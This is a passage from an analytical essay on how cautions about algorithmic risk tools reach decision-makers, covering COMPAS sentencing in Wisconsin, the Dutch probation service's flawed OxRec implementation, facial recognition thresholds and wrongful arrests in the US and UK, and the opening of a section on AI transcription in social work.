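The objection is right about the cautions, and the court had more useful material available. Its opinion noted that a 2010 California study had found that the general recidivism scale met the conventional standard, an AUC of 0.70, but the violence scale did not. It also quoted the corrections department's explanation that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failing supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence. A judge who knew this could check the offender's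 record for violence before giving the violence score any weight. That might have helped Zilly, whose rating for violence was worse than his rating for general reoffending. The court left both points out of the advisement, so the warning judges receive is vaguer than the opinion.

The department could also have made the caution about norm groups more precise, because its research had suggested that switching to Wisconsin norms would change the distribution of scores only slightly. A judge who knew this could have worried less about the national sample and more about the lack of validation.

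The objection has less force against the limits on use. A judge who obeys the instruction not to let a score affect the severity of a sentence ignores the score, so she doesn't need to know how far to discount it. But an exception weakens this instruction. Although scores may not determine whether someone goes to prison, they may be one factor in deciding whether he can live safely in the community. For an offender on the border between prison and probation, those are practically the same decision. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, told ProPublica after the ruling that, other things being equal, a high score would make a person much less likely to avoid prison or get the minimum sentence.

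Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to set a firmer limit in her concurring opinion, writing that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. A careful judge will use the word "consider", and an appeals court can hardly tell the two apart except by the judge's wording.

The advisement's limits also apply only to risk scores, since Loomis had not challenged the needs scales, which can lengthen a sentence too. In *State v. Samsa* (2014), the trial judge rejected a low risk score, treated high needs scores as evidence that the defendant was more dangerous, and imposed the maximum five years' initial confinement for sexual assault. Northpointe states in its guide that the basic scales, which include the needs scales, are "not meant to be predictive". The Wisconsin Court of Appeals nevertheless approved the judge's use of COMPAS.

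Some critics concluded that no wording of the warnings would be good enough. The Harvard comment suggested excluding tools whose makers keep their methods secret, or restricting them until more studies exist. Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, argued that the warnings gave defendants no real protection and called for a moratorium on COMPAS in sentencing. These proposals would spare judges from having to discount scores, but would also stop them from using low scores to keep people out of prison, which the court had expressly allowed.

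### After the ruling

In *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, equivant announced that the court had affirmed the use of COMPAS in sentencing, but also quoted the condition that judges observe the limitations and cautions. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017. A year later, Iowa's Supreme Court upheld the use of a different tool, the Iowa Risk Revised, in *State v. Guise* (Loudermilk Bhatia, *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism*, 2024).

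Wisconsin's presentence reports do seem to have changed. In March 2017, eight months after the ruling, the corrections department's reentry project manager, Jared Hoy, told a state council concerned with people leaving prison that the department had added information for judges to the reports (Council on Offender Reentry, 2017). His remark is good evidence that reports carried some kind of message, but the meeting's minutes do not give its wording or establish that every report had it.

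The validation study was still unfinished at that point, about five years after COMPAS went into use statewide. Hoy said it was meant to determine whether the tool predicted accurately across the entire population, and that researchers were trying to obtain arrest data. It is unclear whether the department completed the study. In 2024, Loudermilk Bhatia was still recommending rigorous external validation of the risk tools states use.

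Hoy also told the council that COMPAS was correct about 70 to 73 per cent of the time, depending on the study. This looks like an AUC that someone has misread as a share of correct predictions. ProPublica made the same mistake. *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Needs Assessment Study*, by the state's Division of Criminal Justice Services, reported an AUC of 0.71, which ProPublica described as 71 per cent accuracy. An AUC of 0.71 means that if you pair a person who reoffended with one who didn't, the tool will have scored the reoffender higher about 71 per cent of the time, not that 71 of every 100 people rated high risk will reoffend. In Broward County, Florida, ProPublica found that 61 per cent of the people COMPAS had rated likely to reoffend were arrested again within two years, although Northpointe disputed its analysis.

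According to Hoy, professional judgment alone is right only 51 or 52 per cent of the time, which is close to the coin toss mentioned in the Dutch podcast about OxRec. He urged staff to combine the score with their own judgment and to override it where necessary. But people who hear that the tool is right seven times in ten, and they are right only five, have little reason to discount it.

For her bachelor's thesis at the University of Chicago, Loudermilk Bhatia interviewed experts and used booking and release data from Wisconsin's corrections department to test whether people with higher COMPAS risk levels received longer sentences. People rated high-risk were more likely to return to prison than those rated medium- or low-risk, so the ratings had some predictive value. But she found no relationship on average between risk level and sentence length, and concluded that judges depart from COMPAS.

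This is weaker evidence of judicial independence than it appears. People who commit the gravest crimes may get long sentences despite low scores. A California judge told ProPublica that a man who had molested a child every day for a year could come out as low risk because he had a job, while a homeless drunk would look high risk. Such cases could hide an effect of the scores on sentences among people who committed similar crimes. A score may also influence whether someone goes to prison at all, which a comparison of sentence lengths can miss. The study also does not show what effect the advisement had.

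ProPublica reported in May 2016 that Wisconsin had stopped including scores in presentence reports until the Supreme Court decided the Loomis case. Judges therefore first saw scores with the department's short warning, then no scores, and later scores with added information. Comparing sentences for similar offenders across these periods could help separate the effect of the scores from that of the warning, though a researcher would have to account for the new norm groups and other changes in sentencing over the same years. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, and the advisement's effect on sentences remains unmeasured.

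## OxRec in the Dutch probation service

Unlike Wisconsin's courts, the Dutch probation service had a validation study on local offenders. It commissioned the study from OxRec's developers before it started using the tool in 2018, so it heard about the limitations directly from the people who had found them. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, officers at the service's three organisations filled in OxRec more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. They use the result when advising prosecutors, courts and prisons, for example on whether someone should have treatment or stay away from a certain street. A warning about OxRec therefore has to reach both the officer who writes the advice and the judge who reads it.

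### From 13 facts to a label

The officer enters the person's sex, age, marital status, education, employment, income and neighbourhood score, the length of any detention, whether the current offence was violent, any earlier violent offence, and any problems with alcohol, drugs or mental health. The software adds up the weights for these answers and converts the sum into a percentage and a label. In the formula for violent reoffending, for example, drug misuse adds 0.4117 and being a woman subtracts 1.364. For general reoffending, which covers any new offence within two years, a risk below 30 per cent is low, 30 to 50 is medium and above 50 is high. For violent reoffending, the boundaries are 10 and 30 per cent.

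OxRec's weights come from data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners held at some point between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch service applies them to prisoners, to convicted people who were never detained and to suspects awaiting trial.

### What the validation study recorded

Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, followed 9,072 people released from Dutch prisons and 6,329 others whom the probation service had assessed after a conviction. The AUC for violent reoffending was 0.68. The Inspectorate gives the Swedish figure as 0.75, and the developers give it as 0.76. A somewhat lower AUC may be normal when OxRec is used outside Sweden, since Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, found an AUC of 0.71.

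Other figures in the Dutch study would have been more informative to an officer. Only 12 per cent of the prisoners who later committed a violent offence had a high score for violence, and 27 per cent of the prisoners with a high score committed one. The developers noted that the boundary for "high" was not useful for people who had not been in prison, because very few of them had a predicted risk above it.

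The original formula also overestimated risk. In Sweden 59 per cent of released prisoners reoffended within two years, compared with 44 per cent of the Dutch prisoners and 28 per cent of the Dutch non-prisoners. The developers kept the Swedish weights and changed only how the formula converts their sum into a percentage. They made a separate version for each Dutch group because the two groups reoffended at such different rates.

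After this recalibration the predicted totals matched the actual ones, and the developers saw no need to calculate new weights. The Inspectorate disagrees, because the service had changed what the questions meant. In Sweden, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month. The Dutch version also counts volunteering and looking after one's children. The definitions differ for 11 of the 13 facts, so weights calculated for the Swedish definitions may not fit the Dutch ones. The service could have retrained OxRec on the data it had collected since 2018, but did not.

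Fazel and colleagues had written that the changed definitions might partly explain the weaker result, and that anyone using OxRec on new cases should define the facts more precisely. They also wrote that the tool "cannot be used to monitor risk in the community", because it assesses a person at a single moment. The service uses it in supervision cases as well as for advice. Officers respect this limitation if they fill it in once, at the start of supervision, but not if they repeat it to see whether someone's risk is falling. The Inspectorate does not specify which they do.

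### People with severe mental illness

OxRec originally used two more facts, migration background and severe mental illness such as psychosis. The service left out migration background to avoid discriminating. It instead gives everyone 30.75 per cent of the weight for migrants, which was the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners.

The developers left out severe mental illness because the Dutch records did not contain it. They calculated every score as if nobody had such an illness, on the grounds that it was rare (3 per cent of the Swedish prisoners had one). This was reasonable in a study of 15,401 people, since the omission hardly affects the average and recalibration corrects for the difference, but it is much less so when an officer is assessing a man with psychosis. The officer can record that the man has mental health problems, but the software has no place to enter the psychosis,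 so his score is lower than the original tool would have given.

The score's omission of psychosis was deliberate, so even flawless software would have reproduced it. The developers documented the omission in the notes to their formulas for violent reoffending. Few limitations would have been easier to pass on, since officers often know that a client has psychosis and could have learned from one line on the screen that the score ignored it.

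### Three faults in the software

The service built OxRec into its own case system. The Inspectorate compared the program code and its version history with the published study, and found three faults that had been there since 2018:

- The software applied the prisoners' formula to people who had not been detained, and the other formula to prisoners.
- It treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. Because of the swap, these people got the prisoners' formula after all, so the two faults cancelled out.
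- For general reoffending, the weight for drug misuse was 0.512 when it should have been 0.571, which made drug users look less risky.

The published formulas make it possible to work out when the swap matters. For general reoffending within two years, the calculation is

chance = 1 − S^exp(c × (w − 0.039))

where w is the sum of a person's weights and 0.039 is the adjustment for the missing migration question. S sets the starting level of risk and c controls how strongly the weights count. For prisoners S is 0.4450 and c is 0.8604, and for everyone else they are 0.5612 and 0.7741.

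For a man with a community sentence whose weights add up to zero, the correct formula gives a 43 per cent chance of reoffending, which is a medium risk. The software used the formula for prisoners, so his officer would have seen 54 per cent and the word "high".

| Person | Correct result | Result with the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Not detained, weights add up to 0 | 43%, medium | 54%, high |
| Detained for a year, weights add up to 0 | 54%, high | 43%, medium |
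| Not detained, weights add up to −0.5 | 32%, medium | 40%, medium |

In the last row the error is eight percentage points, but the label stays the same because both results fall between 30 and 50 per cent. Among people who had not been detained, the swap moved those whose correct figure was between about 24 and 30 per cent from low to medium, and those between about 40 and 50 per cent from medium to high. It therefore labelled people "high" in a group where the developers had said hardly anyone should be.

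The wrong drug weight had a much smaller effect. In these examples, it would lower a drug user's result by one or two points, which would change the label only for someone just above a boundary.

### How many people got the wrong label

The Inspectorate ran every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million in all, through OxRec twice, once as the developers intended and once as the service used it, with the two facts missing and the software faults included.

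| Label | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

About 21 per cent of the labels for general reoffending were wrong, as were about 6 per cent of those for violent reoffending, where the two formulas differ less. The predicted general risk was too low in 75 per cent of the combinations and too high in the rest, by an average of 4.9 and 6.2 percentage points respectively.

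These are shares of combinations, though, and people are not spread evenly over them. Severe mental illness appears in half of the combinations because the answer is either yes or no. Three of the four answers about detention are six months or longer, and the swap lowered the predicted risk only for people in those three groups, who made up about 13 per cent of the Dutch validation study. People who had not been detained, whose predicted risk the swap raised, made up 41 per cent. If the service's caseload since 2018 has been at all similar, the swap raised more scores than it lowered.

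The Inspectorate's conclusion that the errors mostly made people look less dangerous may therefore be wrong for actual cases. The Inspectorate explained its method in an appendix and wrote that it had not examined in which cases the label had really changed, but these qualifications were not widely repeated. The press release, which Security Management reprinted as *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering*, states that the service misjudged the risk in about a quarter of its advice, usually underestimating it. *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (DutchNews.nl, 2026) reported that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time". An error rate of 20 per cent would be low for a tool of this kind. In the validation study, 40 per cent of the prisoners with a high score for general reoffending did not reoffend within two years, and no programming error was involved.

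The press release does not explain how 21 per cent became "about a quarter". The Inspectorate may have rounded up, or it may have counted a case as wrong if either of its two labels was wrong. The share of cases wrong in this sense must be between 21 and 27 per cent, and would be about 26 per cent if the two kinds of error were unrelated.

### What officers learned about the tool

Officers heard in training that OxRec was reliable and that they should take it seriously. The podcast that compared their judgment to a coin toss also discussed what to do when OxRec rated a risk as low but the officer thought it was medium. According to the podcast, the officer could check whether the percentage was one or two points below the boundary and adjust her judgment accordingly. But in the Inspectorate's simulation, the percentages for general reoffending were off by about five points on average, so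 a gap of one or two points meant little.

Other training material was more cautious and said that the algorithms only supplemented officers' judgment and that officers could depart from the result if they gave reasons. But the software made it easier to agree with the result. It automatically copied the percentage and the label into the officer's report, then immediately prompted her for her final judgment. The Inspectorate saw a risk of anchoring here, which the *Harvard Law Review* comment had also described in Wisconsin. Officers also could not see the weights, so they could not tell which facts had produced a high score.

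The Inspectorate interviewed five officers. Some gave OxRec as much weight as their own assessment, and said that it saved them some thinking and could settle a doubtful case. Others stressed that they still had to justify their assessment in full and could disagree with the tool. Officers' final judgments matched OxRec's label in 78 per cent of cases, but nobody knows how often they would have matched if the officers had not seen the label. A study by the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam found that OxRec and criminal history had the most influence on the final judgment of general risk, and that OxRec had the most influence on the judgment of violence risk. It nevertheless concluded that the tool was not decisive.

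### From the report to the judgment

Every advisory report stated that the officer had used OxRec and gave the percentage and the label. The Inspectorate mentions no accompanying caution like the one Wisconsin requires. It searched published court judgments and found 97 that referred to OxRec's estimates. All of these references concerned general reoffending, the estimate that the software faults affected most. The judges cited the label, and occasionally the percentage, as support for the probation service's advice.

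Dutch courts publish only some of their judgments, and a judge can rely on an OxRec score without naming it, so the real number is probably higher. The 97 references show that scores reached judges, but not that a score changed a sentence, because the judge may have reached the same decision from the rest of the report. The Inspectorate did not measure OxRec's effect on the service's advice, or the effect of that advice on prosecutors and courts.

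### The tools for sexual offences

For men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, officers also use up to three tools from North America. STATIC-99R covers ten facts that are fixed or change only with age, such as earlier convictions and whether any victim was a stranger. STABLE-2007 scores 13 things that can change, including loneliness and impulsiveness. ACUTE-2007 scores seven that can change quickly, such as access to potential victims. The service used STATIC-99R about 1,500 times a year, STABLE-2007 about 1,100 times and ACUTE-2007 about 400 times.

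The Inspectorate found no coding errors in these tools, but it found much less evidence that they work in the Netherlands. Researchers had tested STATIC-99R on Dutch prisoners and patients from 1995 to 2002, but not on suspects, whom probation officers also assess. The service had no record of a Dutch validation of the other two tools.

Their labels are also easy to misread. According to the developers of STATIC-99R, "high" starts at a 19.6 per cent chance of reoffending. A 20 per cent chance would be medium on OxRec's scale for violence and low on its scale for general reoffending. A lower boundary can be justified for rarer and more serious crimes, but officers see only the label and not the percentage.

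When officers use more than one of the tools, they have to combine the results themselves. They start with the STATIC-99R label and raise it one level if the STABLE-2007 result is high, so "moderate-high" becomes "high". The rule is in the manuals, which together run to more than 560 pages. Officers get about six months of training for these cases, so they are better prepared than OxRec's users. The trained officers' final judgments matched the tools in 82 per cent of cases.

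### The warning about discrimination

In 2020 Gijs van Dijck warned in the *Nederlands Juristenblad*, a Dutch law journal, that OxRec's neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling. Many people with a migration background live in the same districts, so a poor neighbourhood score can partly stand in for ethnicity even though the form doesn't ask about it. The warning reached senior officials within weeks. The probation service replied in the same journal, in an article co-written by OxRec developer Seena Fazel, that the Dutch version did not ask about ethnicity. The minister, Dekker (2020), told parliament that the neighbourhood score reflected socio-economic status. Neither reply addressed Van Dijck's point, since a measure of poverty can also be a proxy for ethnicity.

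To reassure critics, the service also argued that the neighbourhood score changed the predicted risk by only 0 to 2 per cent on average. An effect that small weakens the case for keeping the score. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards neighbourhood and level of income as likely proxies for race or nationality, and accepts them only under strict conditions, including proof that they substantially improve the prediction. The service never compared OxRec with and without them. The Inspectorate found that in five years the service had taken no steps to measure, prevent or reduce discrimination. DutchNews.nl reported that Jessica Westerik, the service's director, told the television programme Nieuwsuur that the service had taken the warning "very seriously" but had seen enough scientific evidence that both factors were relevant. Such evidence could show that the two factors predict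 reoffending, but not how much accuracy OxRec would lose without them or whether the gain justified treating ethnic groups differently.

### Suspension and aftermath

The Inspectorate told the service's directors about its first findings in July 2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn. OxRec's entry in the government's Algorithm Register, last changed on 15 December, listed the tool as "in use". The service suspended it on 12 February 2026, the day the Inspectorate's report came out. At the usual rate, officers would have filled in OxRec about 25,000 times between July and February.

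In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (2026), a written exchange with a member of parliament, State Secretary Van Bruggen defended the delay on the grounds that suspension affected the daily work of many officers and the service needed time to agree on new procedures. That is plausible, but it fits poorly with the service's description of OxRec as a "mirror" for officers' own judgment, which the justice ministry repeated in *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026). A tool that only reflects a judgment the officer has already made should be fairly easy to do without. The service could also have warned officers and judges while it prepared the suspension. The ministry's accounts mention arrangements for the suspension with prosecutors, courts and prisons, but no such warning.

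Fazel told NL Times (2026) that errors in the local software caused the flawed predictions, and that OxRec's original developers had not been involved. This is a fair answer on the swapped formulas and the drug weight, but not on the missing question about severe mental illness, which the developers themselves had left out of the Dutch formulas. The developers had also concluded that these formulas could be used for individuals.

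Westerik could not rule out that the errors had led to early releases or longer sentences, but thought it very unlikely. In an internal briefing, *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), the ministry acknowledged that the service's advice influences decisions such as whether to hold a suspect before trial. But the ministry and Van Bruggen both said that nobody could establish afterwards whether the faults had changed any advice, because an officer's judgment could not be reconstructed. In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)* (2026), Van Bruggen answered "no" when asked whether anyone was known to have demonstrably received an unjustly heavier punishment because of an algorithm.

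If the service has kept the answers that officers entered, it can recalculate the scores and count how many people received a wrong label, and whether it was too high or too low. It could then reread the reports in which the officer's final judgment matched a wrong label, starting with those on people who are still in prison. This would not prove what the officer would otherwise have advised, but it would identify real people who may have been affected, whereas the simulation used imaginary ones. Without such a check, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody was harmed.

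During the suspension, officers assess risk without OxRec, and colleagues check their work. The service has commissioned a privacy impact assessment and is investigating whether the neighbourhood and income questions discriminate. Van Bruggen has said the service will remove these questions only if they discriminate without justification. The service continues to use the three sexual-offence tools and intends to bring OxRec back once it has made all the improvements. Van Bruggen promised parliament a progress report in autumn 2026, but it is unclear whether the report has appeared.

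## Facial recognition in police investigations

Unlike OxRec's percentages, facial recognition results often reach police officers with a warning attached. In the United States, the usual warning is that a result is an investigative lead and not grounds for arrest. The United Kingdom's interior ministry, the Home Office, describes results as intelligence, not evidence, in a *Summary* (2025) of tests on the national system. It requires officers to look for other support before they act on a match. In the best-known American case, the state police put the warning on the result itself, much as Wisconsin puts its written advisement in the presentence report, so the warning was very unlikely to be lost before the result reached the detective.

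### Candidates and thresholds

In a retrospective search, police have a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a shop's camera, and look for the same face in a database of photos. The software gives each photo a similarity score and lists the highest-scoring ones in order. An officer then compares the faces by eye.

Some face in the database will always be the most similar to the suspect's, even if the suspect's photo isn't there. A match threshold deals with this by removing every candidate below a set score. A high threshold removes more of the wrong people but also some correct matches.

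*Facial Recognition Technologies* (National Physical Laboratory, 2025) measured this trade-off for the software that British police use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory photographed 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photos, which police take of people they arrest. The table applies the laboratory's rates to 1,000 searches for people whose photo is in the database and 1,000 for people whose photo is not.

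| Threshold | In the database: right person found | In the database: right person missed | Not in the database: wrong person returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 919 | 81 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 974 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 5 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 998 | 2 | 326 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 finds 71 more suspects but adds 27 searches that return only wrong candidates. Lowering it again to 0.70 finds just eight more suspects and adds another 299 such searches. The tradeoff is worse if few suspects are in the database. If only one in ten were, 1,000 searches at 0.70 would find about 100 suspects, and another 293 would return only wrong candidates.

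### From a search report to a warrant in Detroit

In October 2018 a man stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police ran a still from the shop's surveillance video through facial recognition software, which returned an old driving-licence photo of Robert Williams. The state police wrote in capital letters on their report to Detroit that it was "an investigative lead only" and not probable cause for arrest, the level of evidence that American police need for an arrest warrant.

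A Detroit detective then put Williams's photo in a lineup of six and showed the lineup to a security contractor who worked for the shop. She picked Williams, though she had seen the theft only on video. The detective applied for a warrant, and a magistrate approved it. In January 2020 police arrested Williams, who had not committed the theft, at his home and held him for about 30 hours.

The detective had the warning and took a further step, a lineup, before the arrest. But the lineup added almost nothing to the evidence from the software's match. The software had selected Williams because he looked like the man in the video, so a witness who had seen the thief only in that video was likely to choose him too.

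Williams sued with help from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the lawsuit alleged that the detective had misled the magistrate by leaving information out of the warrant application, and that the city had neither a policy on facial recognition nor training in its dangers. If so, the warning reached the detective, but the magistrate, who could have stopped the arrest, was not fully informed of how weak the evidence was. The city settled, and the United States District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) states that the agreement is not an admission of liability.

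The ACLU of Maryland argued in a letter to the state's police that such warnings must be clearer to prevent wrongful arrests. In most of the known wrongful arrests, it wrote, police had received a warning. These cases are good evidence that the warnings can fail, but they do not show how often that happens.

### Arrests without other evidence

In January 2025, The Washington Post looked at a wider set of cases, reviewing documents from 23 police departments that had detailed records of their facial recognition use, according to an extract on Slashdot, a technology news site. Fifteen of the departments, in 12 states, had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. The newspaper wrote in *Arrested by AI*, its entry for the Online Journalism Awards, that in most cases this broke the department's own rules.

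The figure of 15 out of 23 counts departments, not arrests, and a single arrest was enough to put a department among the 15. Departments with detailed records may also be unusual, and possibly more careful than the rest. Still, the count shows that officers in many places ignored a written rule, so Detroit's lack of a policy in 2020 cannot be the whole explanation.

Despite the warning, some officers also described results as certain. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, quotes the Post's examples from police files. One officer called an uncorroborated result a "100% match", and another wrote that police had used the software to "immediately and unquestionably" identify a suspected thief. A prosecutor or judge who relied on such a file would not know that the result was only a lead.

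The Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after facial recognition matches. Police in St Louis arrested one of the eight people, Christopher Gatlin, in August 2021. He could not pay a $75,000 bond and needed more than two years to clear his name. The ACLU of Georgia's later *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists at least 14 people.

### The Detroit settlement

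Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000, ABC News reported in *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*, and in June 2024 it accepted detailed rules for its police. The main ones appear in the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy*:

- Police may not arrest anyone solely because of a facial recognition result, or because of a lineup that directly follows one.
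- They may not hold a lineup at all unless independent and reliable evidence links the person to the crime.
- They must train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher rate of misidentifying people of colour.
- They must audit all cases since 2017 in which they used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant.

Police and prosecutors must also tell defence lawyers about the use of facial recognition, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). If the audit finds an arrest made without independent evidence, a prosecutor must be told. The court can enforce the agreement for four years, until June 2028.

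Under the rule on lineups, the detective could not have gone from the search report to the warrant the way he did. The rule is also easier to follow than the report's "not probable cause" warning, because it specifies what an officer must get before the next step, and a supervisor can check whether the officer got it.

Detroit's experience before the settlement gives some reason for caution about police policies. The police department told Michigan Public that after Williams's arrest it had adopted a specific policy with three independent sign-offs. In 2023 a woman said that Detroit police had wrongly charged her with carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, and the police chief, James White, announced further rules. Sign-offs on a match do little good if a detective can still go straight from the match to a lineup. The settlement differs from the earlier policy partly because it prevents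 this and partly because a court can enforce it.

### Bias in Britain's national database

British police have a more specific warning from the National Physical Laboratory, which found that the software returned wrong people far more often for some groups than for others. The table shows how many of every 1,000 searches for people not in the database still returned someone.

| Person in the picture | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.70 |
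|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0 | 99 | 716 |
| Asian men | 0 | 53 | 386 |
| Asian women | 0 | 30 | 480 |
| Black men | 0 | 4 | 268 |
| White women | 0 | 1 | 149 |
| White men | 0 | 0 | 84 |

In the test, a threshold of 0.90 removed this disparity, but the software found people in the database at different rates: 98 per cent of Asian people, 91 per cent of white people and 87 per cent of black people. A missed match can leave a crime unsolved, whereas a false match can lead police to an innocent person.

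That innocent person has a custody photo in the database and is usually of the same sex and ethnicity as the suspect. The laboratory estimated who the wrong top candidates would be if police searched for people in the same proportions as they arrest them. At a threshold of 0.70, black women would make up about 9 per cent of these candidates, although they account for 1 per cent of the arrests. Asian men would make up 27 per cent, against 7 per cent of the arrests.

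The test conditions were easier than those in police work. The test photos were sharp, while a suspect's picture may be a blurred frame from a security camera. The Police National Database also holds about 19 million searchable photos, roughly 100 times as many as the test used, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike. However, the laboratory did not examine how many wrong candidates officers would have rejected by eye.

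The police were using a version of Cognitec's software that was released in 2020 and has been updated several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

### Raising the threshold, and lowering it again

The Home Office commissioned the laboratory's work in winter 2023 and published the results on 4 December 2025, more than a year after police leaders learned of the bias. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reconstructed the events from documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the country's forces. Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false matches for women than for men, and differences between racial groups. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the laboratory had found false matches to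 be more likely for women, black people and people aged 40 or under.

The NPCC responded by ordering a higher threshold. Because this was set in the software, it protected people even if the officer running a search had never heard of the bias. A month later the NPCC reversed the decision because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches with a potential match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent, and a "once effective tactic" now produced "results of limited benefit". The same documents acknowledged that the higher threshold had significantly reduced the bias.

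The fall from 56 to 14 per cent doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost, so it is a weaker argument for the lower threshold than it sounds. In the laboratory's test, going from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 per cent of the correct matches. If the same was true of real searches, most of the results that disappeared contained only wrong people. But blurred pictures may score low even when the match is right, in which case the police lost many genuine suspects. The figures Wilding and Boffey report don't separate lost results that contained the right person from those that didn't, so the police would have to take a sample and establish how many had led to the right person.

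The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell the journalists which threshold police now use, but the Home Office disclosed in its summary that, at the police's setting, the software finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches for people in the database. The laboratory found a rate that high only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where at least 99 in 1,000 searches for black women who were not in the database returned somebody else.

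The summary is much vaguer about that side of the trade-off. The Home Office wrote that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software is more likely to include "some demographic groups" incorrectly. An officer who read only the summary would not learn which groups, or that the rate of these errors for black women was about 100 times the rate for white women at one of the settings tested. The full figures were published in a separate technical report.

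The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had heard nothing until late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this disappointing because her office had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. Two of the elected commissioners who oversee local forces wrote for their association, the APCC, that police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards.

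### How well officers check the matches

Police argue that accepting more wrong candidates is justified because the technology catches dangerous people and officers reject the mistakes. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) describes a murder in a Coventry nightclub. A member of the public had taken pictures inside, and police quickly matched one to a man in the national database. They followed up this lead and found the victim's blood on his clothing, which connected him to the killing. A court sentenced him to life imprisonment.

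Speed matters too, since clothing gets washed and suspects leave town. The London Metropolitan Police's *Retrospective facial recognition equality impact assessment* reports that 410 searches in sexual offence cases produced 131 intelligence matches. The force also used the technology after a murder at the 2024 Notting Hill Carnival, and corroborated the leads before the suspects were charged. A threshold that hid many such leads would harm investigations.

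The Home Office adds that a trained operator and an investigating officer both review every match before anyone acts on it. Most wrong matches probably go no further. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, reports that British police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74 per cent returned at least one possible match. That is about 216,000 searches, but few wrongful arrests have become public.

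Checking a facial recognition match by eye can fail. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) describes the arrest of Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer from Southampton, in January 2026. Police suspected him of a burglary in Milton Keynes, a town more than 100 miles away that he had never visited. He spent ten hours in a cell before officers showed him a picture of the suspect, and they laughed when he asked whether it looked anything like him. His photo was in the database because police had kept it after arresting him by mistake in 2021 and releasing him without charge.

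Thames Valley Police told Choudhury that bias in the technology may have contributed to his arrest. The force denied racial profiling, saying officers had compared the pictures themselves. But comparing two similar faces by eye provides the same kind of evidence as the match, as the lineup did in Detroit. Choudhury was working during the burglary, which police could have checked before arresting him, and Wilding mentions no other evidence against him. A month before the arrest, the Home Office had announced that police had reissued their guidance on checking matches, although the search that produced his name may have come before that.

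In the other case, South Wales Police paid damages in November 2025 to a black man whom officers had wrongly arrested over stalking offences. Somebody apparently picked him by eye from a list of candidates on which the software had ranked him 32nd, so this was not simple automation bias. A low threshold makes the list of lookalikes longer, which gives officers more chances to make that mistake.

According to the NPCC's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by that same month. The South Wales search may have used a different database, but the absence of reports is weak reassurance either way, because people whom police question and release may never find out why the police came. Choudhury learned about the match only because he complained.

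In August 2026 the ICO published audits of police forces, which found that they complied with data protection law less well in retrospective searches than in live facial recognition, where cameras scan passers-by. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports gaps in oversight, training and checks for bias. The ICO made 107 recommendations to five forces, which accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. On 4 November, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the government promised new laws and an independent watchdog. It has also bought a replacement algorithm, which the Home Office says police can use at settings with no significant difference between demographic groups.

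Later in November, the police inspectorate reported on an investigation that the Home Office had requested after the laboratory's report. CaraComp quotes the inspectorate's conclusion that officers in some cases placed "excessive reliance on potential matches without carrying out sufficient checks". The inspectors also found that police do not always record their searches. Without those records, nobody can count how often a wrong match made someone a suspect, or how often an officer heeded the warning and looked for other evidence first.

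## AI transcription tools in social work

Councils in England and Scotland use AI tools that record a social worker's conversation with a family, transcribe it and turn the transcript into a case note or an assessment. The worker checks the draft and copies it into the council's system, where it becomes her record. Unlike a detective who receives a facial recognition result, someone who opens the social work file may not know that software produced part of it.

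In these tools, a speech recognition model turns speech into text, and a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, writes the summary. Either model can add something nobody said. A developer's warning about this has to pass to the company that sells the product, then to the council that buys it, then to the social worker, and then to everyone who later relies on the record.

### From OpenAI's model card to other companies' catalogues

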